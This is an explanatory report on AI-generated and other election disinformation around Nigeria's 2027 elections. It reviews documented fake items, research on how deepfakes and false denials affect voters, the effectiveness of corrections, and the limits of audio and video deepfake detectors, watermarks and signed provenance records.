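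The site's vote totals were impossible. In *2027 MOCK ELECTION*, a statement published by State House, Abuja, Tinubu's campaign spokesman Dele Alake objected that the site showed more than 17 million votes from 17,618 polling units. That is about 965 votes per unit, while the average Nigerian unit has fewer than 590 registered voters. Alake added that the options on the ballot had names such as AQUA, BLUE and GOLD.

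The site's operators may not have meant to deceive anyone. Nwafor described a page titled "2027 Public Mock Election Night Simulation", which suggests a game, and labelled "Collation in progress", which suggests an official count. Alake called the group pro-Obi but gave no evidence, and INEC did not identify the operators. There are no public figures for how many people saw the page.

Amupitan mentioned the site in a warning about the use of AI to spread electoral falsehoods, according to allAfrica's *INEC, Police Warn Against Fake News, Political Violence Ahead of 2027 Polls* (2026). Nobody has shown that AI was involved, and a person could easily have typed the three invented totals into a web page by hand.

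### Deutsche Welle's cases

On 25 November, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle reported on suspected AI photographs, some with exaggerated facial features, in INEC's preliminary voter register. allAfrica republished the article as *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026). If the photographs are synthetic, their makers were probably trying to get false entries past INEC, which is a different kind of fraud from misleading the public.

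Lois Ugbede, an assistant editor at DUBAWA, told the broadcaster that AI-driven disinformation was becoming common and that parties were inflating crowds to exaggerate their support. The article does not identify any picture or party. Akintunde Babatunde, who heads CJID, described a lawmaker who had made inflammatory remarks at a rally and then claimed that the clips were manipulated. This sounds a lot like the Fadahunsi case, but Babatunde did not name the lawmaker.

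The article also describes deepfakes that linked candidates to terrorism in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's earlier *Q&A* (2024) lists deepfakes separately from paid posts that tied candidates to militant or separatist groups. Some of what people now remember as deepfakes from 2023 may therefore have been false paid posts that involved no deepfakes.

### Evidence of foreign involvement

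There is little evidence that foreign actors made any of the recent fakes, and DUBAWA does not trace any of them to a foreign maker. It does link the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and the group Team Jorge to efforts to discredit opposition candidates in Nigeria's 2015 presidential race, years before the current AI tools existed. It also reports that Russia pays residents and influencers in African countries to produce content that looks local, and that Iran has used proxy accounts in Nigeria. These are reasons to expect a foreign attempt in 2027.

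It treats the Trump videos as a sign of foreign influence, but that inference is weak because anyone with a video generator can make a fake Trump, including a Nigerian who wants views. One of the clips, in which Trump begged Nigerians to vote for him, came from a TikTok account using the name of a Nigerian influencer, and DUBAWA could not establish who ran it. The AI-generated videos that falsely linked the singer Burna Boy with Burkina Faso's military government might be a better example of foreign influence, since they helped that government's image, but DUBAWA lists them as a celebrity hoax.

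The lack of evidence is not very reassuring. If Russia pays local people to post its material, a fake from a Nigerian account could still be foreign, and an investigator who looked only at public posts would not find the payment.

### How much of it was AI?

The best-documented individual cases divide fairly evenly between those with AI and those without.

| Date | Item | Known reach | Role of AI |
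|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Atiku recording | Thousands of listeners | Disputed; spliced from old speeches |
| March 2023 | Obasanjo recording | 550,800 views | Not shown |
| April 2023 | Obi–Oyedepo call | 6.9 million views | Probably none; the call was probably genuine |
| June 2025 | Yelwata broadcast | No figure | AI-generated |
| July 2025 | Obi with Abacha | 134,000 views | AI-generated |
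| January 2026 | Ajimobi video | No figure | Reported as AI-generated |
| June 2026 | Ekiti crowd pictures | No figure | AI-generated |
| August 2026 | Trump in Ede | No figure | AI or ordinary editing |
| August 2026 | Osogbo result sheet | 125,000 engagements | Not shown |
| August 2026 | Fadahunsi video | No figure | None; users falsely called it AI |
| November 2026 | neis.ng results | No figure | Not shown |

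This balance is misleading because several of the cases come from people who were looking for AI. The coalition's 29 checks from Ekiti and Osun give a fairer count. Ten of the claims checked were correct or partly correct, including a report that police had arrested 146 suspects at a lawmaker's home. The other 19 were false, misleading or unsupported. Two of those, about the crowd in Ado-Ekiti and Trump in Ede, involved AI or possible AI.

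Seven of the 19 presented real pictures, footage or press cuttings from another time or place. One of these, in the pre-election checks by DUBAWA (2026), showed a candidate's wife in Nasarawa State handing out money but was presented as vote-buying in Osun. Three more attached an unsupported claim to a video of a real scene. The last seven were mainly rumours in words, such as invented political deals, plus a phishing scam that used the name of the singer Davido. None of the 29 was a forged document, so the altered Osogbo sheet, which CDD checked separately, is additional to them. CDD's AI-made picture of the Ekiti queue is also additional, unless it is the same image as one already counted.

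The two deepfakes made up about a tenth of the false or unsupported claims that the coalition checked, and neither was a video or a cloned voice. That figure does not measure deepfakes' share of everything Nigerians saw. RoundCheck (2026) reported that the coalition was looking particularly for claims that could cause violence, keep voters at home or damage trust in the election, and CDD Fact Check leaves out opinions, predictions and religious prophecies. A flattering AI picture of a rally might spread widely without seeming urgent enough to check, which would explain why the coalition counted so few deepfakes even though Ugbede said AI content was becoming commonplace.

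Fact-checkers also miss fakes that they never see or do not recognise. A voice note can pass through hundreds of private WhatsApp groups before anyone sends it to them, and they would never record a cloned voice good enough to raise no suspicion. A count of checks also gives a post with fifty readers the same weight as one with five million. The small number of AI fakes in Ekiti and Osun is decent evidence that forgers did not need AI to mislead voters there, but it is a poor guide to January, when a presidential race will give them a national audience and much more reason to work on a convincing voice.

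## Do deepfakes and corrections change what voters believe?

Amupitan told newspaper editors in Enugu on 24 September 2026 that the main danger of synthetic disinformation was "the systemic destruction of public trust", more than belief in any one falsehood. According to Innocent, he also said Nigerians could lose confidence even in genuine results.

A deepfake might change voters' opinions of a candidate, keep them from voting or provoke violence. The existence of deepfakes might also do harm, because politicians can dismiss real recordings as fake. Researchers know much more about opinions and false denials than about turnout and violence, partly because it would be unethical to test the effect on turnout by sending voters a false notice that the election had been postponed.

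### Opinions of candidates

For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands for a week in 2021. Some participants watched a genuine political address and others watched a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch deepfake, a moderate Christian Democrat appeared to deliver a tirade against immigrants.

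Petrova (2026) found in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers mostly doubted the deepfakes but still thought less of the politicians in them. The politicians' own supporters reacted most strongly. Viewers' broader political beliefs did not shift, and most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. If Nigerians react similarly, little of the damage from a fake released in early December would remain by the vote on 16 January, but damage from one released two days before the vote would not have time to fade.

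A fake video may do about as much damage whether or not it is made with AI. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,085 people saw invented scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice. Both deepfakes and ordinarily edited videos hurt the politician's reputation and reduced people's intention to vote for him or her, but text alone did neither.

A larger American study, with 5,750 participants, found that deepfakes fooled people no more often than false headlines or audio did, according to PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters*. This is compatible with the other result, which concerns whether people think worse of a fake's target. Pelosi's case shows that they can do so without believing the fake.

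In an Irish experiment, participants read, heard or watched an invented but plausible story damaging to one of two politicians. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text* reports that the deepfakes could deceive people but may have worked no better than the text version. Researchers in Utah tested 632 Americans with videos about a fictional ballot measure, and the deepfakes moved opinion as much as the real videos did (KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*). Opinion on a fictional measure is easier to move, since nobody had a view of it beforehand.

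Voters are harder to persuade in real campaigns. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of generative AI in elections, cites an analysis of 40 American field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. On average, these had no effect on whom people chose in general elections. Most voters already have loyalties when a campaign starts, and one more message rarely changes them.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a much bigger test of AI-made material than any laboratory study. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting such ads as in the 2024 cycle, and that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of them. The Republicans then suffered heavy losses. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters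 but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows how large his margin would have been without the deepfakes. Attack ads also usually have a known sponsor, whereas someone who forges a phone call by a collation officer will try to stay hidden.

These findings also provide little reassurance about lies concerning the voting process. A Tinubu supporter has a motive to reject a video that attacks Tinubu, but not a message saying that their polling unit has moved.

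### Turnout

Experiments on opinion are a poor guide to turnout. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could change both what people thought and what they did, but found no correlation between the two effects. Supplying information changed attitudes, but they found no evidence that it changed behaviour. They studied AI persuasion in general, not deepfakes, but their result suggests that a fake could keep people from voting without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate.

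The best field evidence comes from ordinary advertising. Simon and Altay describe an eight-month social media campaign, aimed at two million persuadable American voters, that caused small but detectable differences in turnout. A small effect could still matter in Nigeria, where 0.1% of registered voters is about 103,000 people. They would barely affect the national total but could decide a close governorship race if they all lived in one state.

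People have already tried to use deepfakes this way. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) mentions deepfakes that discouraged supporters of opposing parties from voting in an Indian election, but does not estimate how many stayed away. Suleiman reported that Amupitan said in December that people routinely use AI tools to sow confusion about voting procedures. Two of the items the coalition checked in Ekiti and Osun were fakes made, or possibly made, with AI, and neither did this.

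### Violence

The effect of deepfakes on violence is the hardest to measure. For example, the fake Yelwata broadcast appeared days after the massacre there, so any reprisal could have been a response to the killings, the fake or both. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare similar towns that did and did not see the video, but nobody can observe who received it on WhatsApp.

The most worrying African precedent comes from Gabon, where, according to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped to provoke an unsuccessful military coup. Officers who already doubted that the president could govern needed only a reason to disbelieve an official video. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it is the best support for Amupitan's view that distrust can be more dangerous than deception.

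After the American midterms, Open Measures' *After the Vote* reported that the results had raised tensions within online political communities but had not led to disruptive activity. That is mildly reassuring about angry talk online, but it is weak evidence about Nigerian towns where armed groups are already fighting.

### Denying genuine recordings

There are better tests of the liar's dividend. Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, mostly using real scandals in which politicians had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Participants read or watched a report of the scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation. In the statement, the politician either stressed that nobody could know what was true any more or accused opponents of a smear.

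When used against written reports, these denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively, compared with saying nothing. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that opposition to the politician fell by 10 to 12 percentage points. Opposition softened even among supporters of the other party. Against video, the denials helped in only one of four tests.

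These experiments ran from 2021 to late 2022, so the video result may be out of date. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in the first video experiment to 8 per cent in the second, which was also the only one in which denying a video worked. Video generators are much better now, so people have better reasons to doubt a clip.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake improved ratings of the politician in it. In early 2024, they showed real footage of an American politician slurring a speech to a German-language sample of 182 people, mostly students. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point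 scale than those who read the apology.

That gap is large, but an apology admits the offence, so some of the gap probably reflects the damage done by apologising. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of it. Schiff and colleagues compared denying a video with staying silent, which is a harder test for the liar. The liar's dividend for video in 2026 is therefore probably real but much smaller than 1.2 points.

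Neither team tested leaked phone calls, which are what Nigerian politicians are most likely to deny. Listeners to a recording such as the one of Obi and Oyedepo have no face or place to check, so a denial should be easier to believe than it would be for video. Marquart, at the University of Copenhagen, reports a related experiment with 788 people in its second wave. Calling an authentic video message misinformation lowered its credibility for three days, although people's policy preferences stayed the same. That would cover most of the time between the vote and the declaration of a result.

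### Trust in everything else

Amupitan goes further and fears that people will stop trusting true information in general. The experiments provide little evidence for this. Schiff and colleagues generally found that false cries of "fake" did not reduce trust in the media, and Grohmann and colleagues found the same. In the Grohmann study, people who mistook the real video for a deepfake did trust the media slightly less, but they may have been distrustful to begin with.

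Simon and Altay cite one small German experiment that suggests otherwise. People who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them the clip was fake. The participants saw only one short video, and the researchers did not follow up to measure how long the effect lasted.

Warnings about deepfakes can do some of the same damage. In two American survey experiments, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that these warnings did not help people spot manipulated videos and made them more likely to think real videos were fake. The result is older but directly relevant to INEC, whose officials have spent months telling Nigerians that anyone can clone a voice within seconds.

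None of the experiments described here measured trust in an election result, which was Amupitan's main concern. Nigeria's 2023 portal failure did a lot of harm without any deepfake, which suggests that such trust can collapse without AI. Amupitan is right that disbelief in genuine evidence is itself a danger, but "destruction" is too strong a word for effects that, so far, are modest and mostly concern particular politicians and recordings.

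### What happened in elections since 2024

Deepfakes have appeared in most elections in recent years but have made up a small share of the false material. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Zurich, collected media reports from the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024. IPIE (2025) found incidents involving generative AI in 80 per cent of the countries and catalogued 69 per cent of the incidents as harmful. Nearly half had no known source. The 80 per cent figure shows how widespread the technology was, but it does not measure how many fakes each country had or how well known they were.

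Studies that measured AI items as a share of a larger body of material give less cause for alarm. Simon and Altay collected the 2024 figures in the table below. The Canadian figure comes from *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025).

| Election | Material counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India, 2024 | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
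| Bangladesh, 2024 | Claims examined by fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| Several countries, 2024 | 1,695 checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| United States, 2024 | Examples tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Canada, 2025 | Election images on X, Bluesky and Reddit | 5.86% |
| Ekiti and Osun, 2026 | 29 checks by the Nigerian coalition | 7% (two items, one uncertain) |

The Nigerian share is the highest, but it is based on only two items and could easily have been zero or 15 per cent. The Canadian share includes simple logo edits that few people would call deepfakes. The review's closest comparison to Nigeria is South Africa's 2024 election, where a researcher found only a handful of AI-made videos, most of them crude, and far more false headlines and pictures taken out of context.

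Many AI items were not meant to deceive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* concluded that half of its cases from 2024 were not deceptive. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports that 38 per cent of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial, including some that helped campaigns reach more voters.

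None of these reviews identified an election that a deepfake had decided. A study covered by Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* found no conclusive evidence that AI content had changed any major result in 2024. The usual counterexample is Slovakia's 2023 election. A fake recording of a pro-European candidate discussing fraud spread two days before the vote, and he lost, but nobody measured how many Slovaks changed their vote because of it. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling better explain both the result and the recording's popularity.

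### Was the danger overstated?

Simon and Altay argue that deepfakes have not swayed voters in large numbers. They hold that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool, that a false story needs an audience willing to believe it, and that politicians' own lies matter more than software. If deepfakes had had a large effect, they add, there would have been gaps between polls and results or unusual turnout. They also worry that alarm about AI may itself reduce people's trust in democracy.

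This argument is convincing about large effects on national results in 2024 but weaker about small ones, and the two researchers accept that subtler influence could have escaped notice. Polls cannot capture the effect of a recording that emerges after the last one is taken, and a lie that keeps 300 people at home in one ward would not stand out in a national turnout figure. IVADO (2025), a Canadian AI research consortium, considers local elections especially vulnerable because local democracies often lack the resources to respond. Nigeria will elect its state assemblies in hundreds of local contests on 6 February.

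The data have also become scarcer as the tools have improved. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) counted more than 100 national elections due in 2025, but CIVICUS notes that there are no comprehensive figures on that year's deepfakes because news coverage declined. IPIE's database depended on such coverage. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met in Washington days before the 2026 midterms still saw basic questions about AI's effectiveness in elections as open.

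Most deepfakes in the Canadian study came from accounts with few followers and reached few people. Livernoche and colleagues concluded that the threat comes from a few targeted fabrications plausible enough to pass as evidence, rather than from the number of deepfakes. By that reasoning, a believable fake recording from a Nigerian collation centre would matter more than many pictures of Tinubu with Abacha.

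### Corrections

Corrections reliably reduce belief in false claims, but they do less to repair a reputation. In the week-long experiment with Pelosi and the Dutch politician, fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the deepfakes and did not improve the politicians' standing. But in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. One possible reason is that viewers in the first experiment already doubted the extreme speeches, so they learned little from the correction, whereas an invented bribe is easier to believe.

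The type of fake seems to make little difference to how well fact-checks work. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested 982 Americans with text, AI-generated images and real videos taken out of context, and fact-checks reduced the credibility of all three by about the same amount. Fact-checks can also counter false denials. In another experiment by Schiff's team, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain from crying "fake", according to the summary *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*.

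INEC has an easier task than a slandered candidate because it mostly needs people to believe correct facts about dates, places and results. Corrections work best at changing what people believe.

Trials in Africa are encouraging, though they are older and did not involve deepfakes. *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports simultaneous experiments in Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and the United Kingdom. Across the four countries, fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while exposure to the claims raised it by less than 0.07. Most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later, longer than INEC would need a correction to last between a false claim on election day and the declaration of results.

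WhatsApp can carry corrections as well as rumours. In *Countering Misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) worked with a Zimbabwean civil society group that sent messages about COVID-19 to 27,000 subscribers. They randomised when subscribers received the messages and surveyed 864 of them. The messages raised knowledge by 0.26 standard deviations and cut breaches of the lockdown by an estimated 30 percentage points. Such a large change in behaviour deserves some suspicion. The subscribers had also chosen to hear from an organisation they trusted, and INEC cannot assume the same goodwill after 2023.

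In a later South African trial, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) encouraged people to read or listen to fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. Participants became better at recognising new false claims, especially if they received short texts instead of podcasts. Nigeria has less than six months left before the presidential vote, and an INEC campaign that began in early December would have time for three fortnightly messages.

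All these experiments make the generous assumption that the correction reaches the person who saw the lie. On election night, many Nigerians would receive a fake declaration from a relative and never see INEC's denial. A correction that halves belief among the people who read it, but reaches only one in ten of those deceived, would reduce overall belief by 5 per cent.

### Warnings in advance

Advance warnings avoid that race, but general ones work poorly. In the week-long experiment, participants who first read tips on questioning news sources reacted almost exactly like those who had not. The warnings Ternovski and colleagues tested made people doubt real videos.

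Specific facts seem to work better. Carey and colleagues (2025) tested messages in the United States and Brazil that explained how officials keep elections secure. The messages increased confidence in the vote and worked at least as well without an opening warning that somebody might try to mislead the reader. INEC could tell voters that a genuine result sheet cannot appear on the portal before its polling unit has finished counting, and show them where to look up their unit. A voter who knows this can reject some of the most harmful fakes without judging whether a voice is real.

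## How can deepfakes, recycled stories and coordinated campaigns be detected?

Voters can check a doubtful result sheet against the IReV portal, but there is no official website where they can check whether a recording of a collation officer is genuine. Somebody has to examine the recording, and INEC has not named the tools it would use. Fact-checkers, researchers and technology companies have several methods, each of which works only on certain kinds of false material. Software that recognises synthetic voices, for example, cannot detect that a real photograph is from the wrong year.

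### How detectors learn to recognise deepfakes

Most deepfake detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into groups. To build one for speech, developers need many genuine and synthetic recordings. *MLAAD* (2024) describes a public collection of synthetic speech that Müller, Kawa and colleagues still update. They took sentences from real recordings, translated them where necessary and had speech generators read them out. Each generator read 1,000 sentences in each language it was used for. The September 2026 version contains 1,153.6 hours of speech from 205 generators.

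The developers cut the recordings into clips, often about five seconds long. Some classifiers work directly on the sound wave, while others use a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. The classifier gives each clip a score, and the training software adjusts the classifier slightly after each mistake. It gradually learns to detect traces that speech generators leave behind, including some that people cannot hear.

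The developers then choose a threshold, and the detector flags every clip that scores beyond it. A strict threshold catches more fakes but also produces more false positives, which are genuine clips wrongly flagged as fake. Researchers often compare detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged. A perfect detector would have a rate of 0 per cent, and tossing a coin would give 50 per cent.

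A classifier can also learn the wrong cue, such as background noise if all the genuine training clips had it and the fakes had none. Müller and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding noise or music to some clips and saving about a fifth in other audio formats. Even so, one of their detectors caught 97 per cent of the fakes in one outside collection but classified only 54 per cent of the clips correctly in another. The first collection contained no genuine speech, so a detector that labelled nearly everything fake would also have done well on it. They trained this detector on the small first version of MLAAD and expect later versions to give much better results.

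### Tests on fakes from social media

Detectors that are almost perfect in the laboratory can do little better than chance on fakes from social media. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 28 hours of genuine and fake speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and three Chinese platforms. They counted a clip as fake if the video included a statement that it was fake or if its content plainly contradicted what the speaker was known to believe, and they left out doubtful cases.

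The researchers ran eleven detectors on this material, and all of them had equal error rates of between about 40 and 50 per cent. One detector, XLSR+AASIST, had a rate of 49.40 per cent, compared with 0.15 per cent on a standard laboratory test and 7.25 per cent on an older set of English fakes from YouTube. The researchers trained it on eight different collections, and the best of these lowered its error rate to 27.65 per cent, which is still far too high for an official verdict on a recording.

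The detectors scored pieces of audio about four seconds long. A longer recording would provide more pieces to score, but combining the scores may not help much. The voice, microphone and generator stay the same throughout a recording, so the detectors' errors on its pieces are probably related.

Detection is difficult partly because new speech generators keep appearing. The MLAAD dataset grew from 175 generators to 205 between May and September 2026, about two a week, and a detector cannot have been trained on generators released after it. Platforms also compress uploads, which removes some of the traces that detectors rely on.

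Commercial detectors may do better than the public ones in these tests, but there is little evidence that they solve the problem. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak of the human rights organisation WITNESS, reports that both commercial and open-source detectors performed poorly on a 2024 collection of real deepfakes, although the open-source ones improved significantly after further training on similar material. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which puts fact-checkers in touch with forensic experts.

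Neural Defend announced in November that its audio deepfake detector had come first on a leaderboard run by another company, Podonos. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) explains that Podonos keeps the correct answers private, which makes it harder for suppliers to tune their products to the test. That is a good way to compare detectors, but coming first only shows that a detector beat its rivals. INEC would need to know how often it was wrong on Nigerian recordings.

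When a video has sound, a detector can also check whether the lips match the words, but the results are still modest. *BabelFake* (2026) tested several detectors on fake videos in five European languages. The best scored 80.99 in English and 83.83 in Spanish, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Given one fake and one genuine video in English, the detector would rate the fake as more suspicious about 81 per cent of the time.

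Detectors also produce more false positives for some groups of people than for others. anlen and Wojciak report that the datasets behind popular video detectors consist largely of white faces, and that detectors were more likely to label material showing other people as fake. In one case from Ghana, darker skin and heavy compression made a politician's video harder to analyse. A detector with the same bias would do the most harm in a country like Nigeria, where almost every genuine video of a candidate shows a Black person.

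Forgers can also change a small part of a genuine recording. *HQ-MPSD* (2025) reports that a detector designed for such partial fakes had an equal error rate of 0.29 per cent in English but did considerably worse in seven languages not in its training data. If a machine generated the word "rig" in the Atiku recording of 2023, for example, a detector that gives a single score for the whole recording could easily miss it.

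### Compressed audio

WhatsApp compresses voice notes with Opus, a format that saves data by discarding details listeners barely notice. Deepfake detectors may depend on those details. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that compression significantly impaired detectors even when the speech still sounded good. With Opus, their performance remained limited even at 256 kilobits per second. WhatsApp voice notes use a much lower rate, so they are probably at least as hard to assess.

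A later study, *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), describes the damage from ordinary formats such as MP3 and Opus as only moderate. The damage was more severe with newer neural codecs, which use an AI model to compress the sound and then rebuild it. Some detectors had learned to treat traces of these codecs as signs of a fake, so they flagged more genuine speech. Such a detector could label a politician's real phone call as fake because the calling app used a neural codec.

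Developers can design detectors to handle poor-quality audio. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents one for poor connections. It clearly separated genuine from fake speech compressed with Opus at every level of data loss tested, but did worse with some other formats. For *RTCFake* (2026), Xue, Yi and colleagues sent speech through real social media and conferencing platforms, including Zoom, and collected about 600 hours of recordings with matching versions from before and after transmission. Their training method significantly improved detection on platforms and in noise that were new to the detector.

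Compression makes detection harder but not impossible. INEC could cheaply test any detection tool by sending a few hundred genuine and synthetic clips through WhatsApp and counting the tool's errors. It should include some clips played on one phone and recorded on another, because anlen and Wojciak report that re-recording often makes publicly available detectors less reliable.

### Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin

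There seems to be no published test of how well detectors work in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Nigerian Pidgin. The closest evidence is *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven public detectors on 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages. Swahili was the only African language. One detector caught 99.62 per cent of the Swahili fakes, another caught 0.22 per cent, and five of the eleven caught fewer than one in ten.

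The 99.62 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the collection contains only fakes, so the researchers could not count false positives. They set each detector's threshold using other collections, where this one had an equal error rate of about 41 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flagged about 41 per cent of genuine clips at that threshold. It may have caught the Swahili fakes mainly because it labels a lot of speech as fake.

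The share of fakes a detector catches can vary greatly between languages. One detector caught 99.85 per cent of Danish fakes but 0.24 per cent of Welsh ones, although the same program had generated both. However, the eleven detectors did not do consistently worse in less-studied languages. On average, they caught about 33 per cent of the fakes in Swahili and 31 per cent in English, and ten of them caught a slightly larger share in languages with few public recordings than across all 66 languages. One possible reason is that speech generators for small languages are cruder and leave more obvious traces. Nobody has measured whether Hausa fakes are harder to catch than English ones, so it would be a mistake to assume that they are.

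Detectors of fake speech seem to handle unfamiliar languages better when they are built on a speech model already trained on many languages. *SpeechFake* (2025) tested detectors trained on English and Chinese fakes in 46 languages. The detectors made more errors in languages they had not been trained on, particularly French and Hindi, but one built on a multilingual speech model generally did well.

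Training data in Nigerian languages is very scarce. The MLAAD collection has 286.5 hours of synthetic English but only 1.8 hours each of Igbo and Yoruba, 1.5 hours of Hausa and no Pidgin. The Nigerian material probably all comes from one speech generator, YarnGPT, since the collection has 5.2 hours from that program and the three languages total 5.1 hours. A detector trained on this material might recognise YarnGPT's Hausa but miss a voice clone made with another program.

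A detector trained only on MLAAD and the genuine speech that accompanies it could also flag genuine Hausa speakers as fake. That genuine speech is all in eight European languages, so the detector's only Hausa examples would be fakes, and it could learn to treat the language itself as a sign of forgery.

*The NaijaVoices Dataset* (2025) already offers genuine recordings to correct this, with 1,800 hours of Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba speech. Fakes to go with them would be cheap to produce. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) produced synthetic speech in Hausa and two other African languages for less than 1 per cent of what real recordings cost, though such low costs also help forgers. Both projects aimed to improve speech recognition, but developers could combine their material to train and test a Hausa detector.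 Pidgin would need separate work, as would speech that switches between English and another language within a sentence, which is common in Nigeria.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose INEC scans 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine clips would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be right. If it caught 70 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the genuine clips, it would raise 70 correct alarms and 990 false ones, and about 7 per cent would be right.

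An error rate of 27.65 per cent, the best result on the social media fakes in *ML-ITW*, would be worse still. The table compares these cases with a small batch of clips that people sent in as suspicious, one in five of them fake.

| Clips | Fakes among them | Share of fakes caught | Share of genuine clips flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
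| 10,000 | 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 70% | 10% | 70 | 990 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72% | 28% | 72 | 2,737 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 90% | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |

When the same detector flags a clip as fake, it is right 15 per cent of the time in the general scan and 82 per cent of the time on the suspicious clips. The chance that a clip is fake depends partly on how common fakes are in the material, and the detector does not have that figure. A score of "97 per cent fake" therefore does not mean a 97 per cent chance that the clip is fake.

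If INEC published every alarm from the better detector in the general scan, it would wrongly denounce 495 genuine recordings while exposing 90 fakes. Some of the 495 might show real misconduct, and the politicians in them could quote INEC in their defence. People therefore have to review the alarms before anyone announces a result. At 20 minutes each, 585 alarms would take 195 hours, or about 20 hours for each of ten reviewers. Software would still save them a lot of work because they wouldn't review the other 9,415 clips, but they would miss the ten fakes among those clips.

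A second detector could reduce false alarms. If INEC acted only when both detectors flagged a clip, and their errors were unrelated, there would be 81 correct alarms and about 25 false ones. But their errors would probably be related, because a noisy or heavily compressed recording is difficult for both.

INEC already uses AI to flag suspected duplicate voter registrations, which staff then examine, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria’s INEC Sets Human Checks for Election AI Ahead of 2027 Vote* (2026). The same article describes Election GPT, a proposed tool that won a 13 million naira prize from Yiaga Africa in October and would check election observers' reports. Its planned media detector would also pass suspicious items to people for review. There is no report that INEC has adopted it.

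### Watermarks and signed records

Companies can also build AI generators that watermark their output as they create it. The watermark is a pattern in the sound or picture that people cannot notice but matching software can find, such as tiny changes to a voice throughout a recording. Google's version is called SynthID.

A watermark is strong evidence that a machine made the material, and checking for one avoids much of the guesswork of a classifier. A missing watermark is not evidence either way, because the generator may never have added one, or a forger running open-source software on their own computer may have removed the code that adds it. Many such programs are available; Borodin and colleagues used 24 open-source speech generators.

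A watermark must also survive later changes to the recording. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) compared watermarks with ordinary detectors after adding noise, trimming the speech, changing its tone and compressing it with Opus at as little as 1 kilobit per second. Many WhatsApp recordings go through several of these changes.

A signed record of origin helps people prove that material is genuine. A camera or editing program calculates a short code from the file, and altering the file would change the code. The program or camera signs the code with a secret digital key and attaches the result to the file, usually with the date and the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is valid and the file is unchanged. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which technology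 and media companies support.

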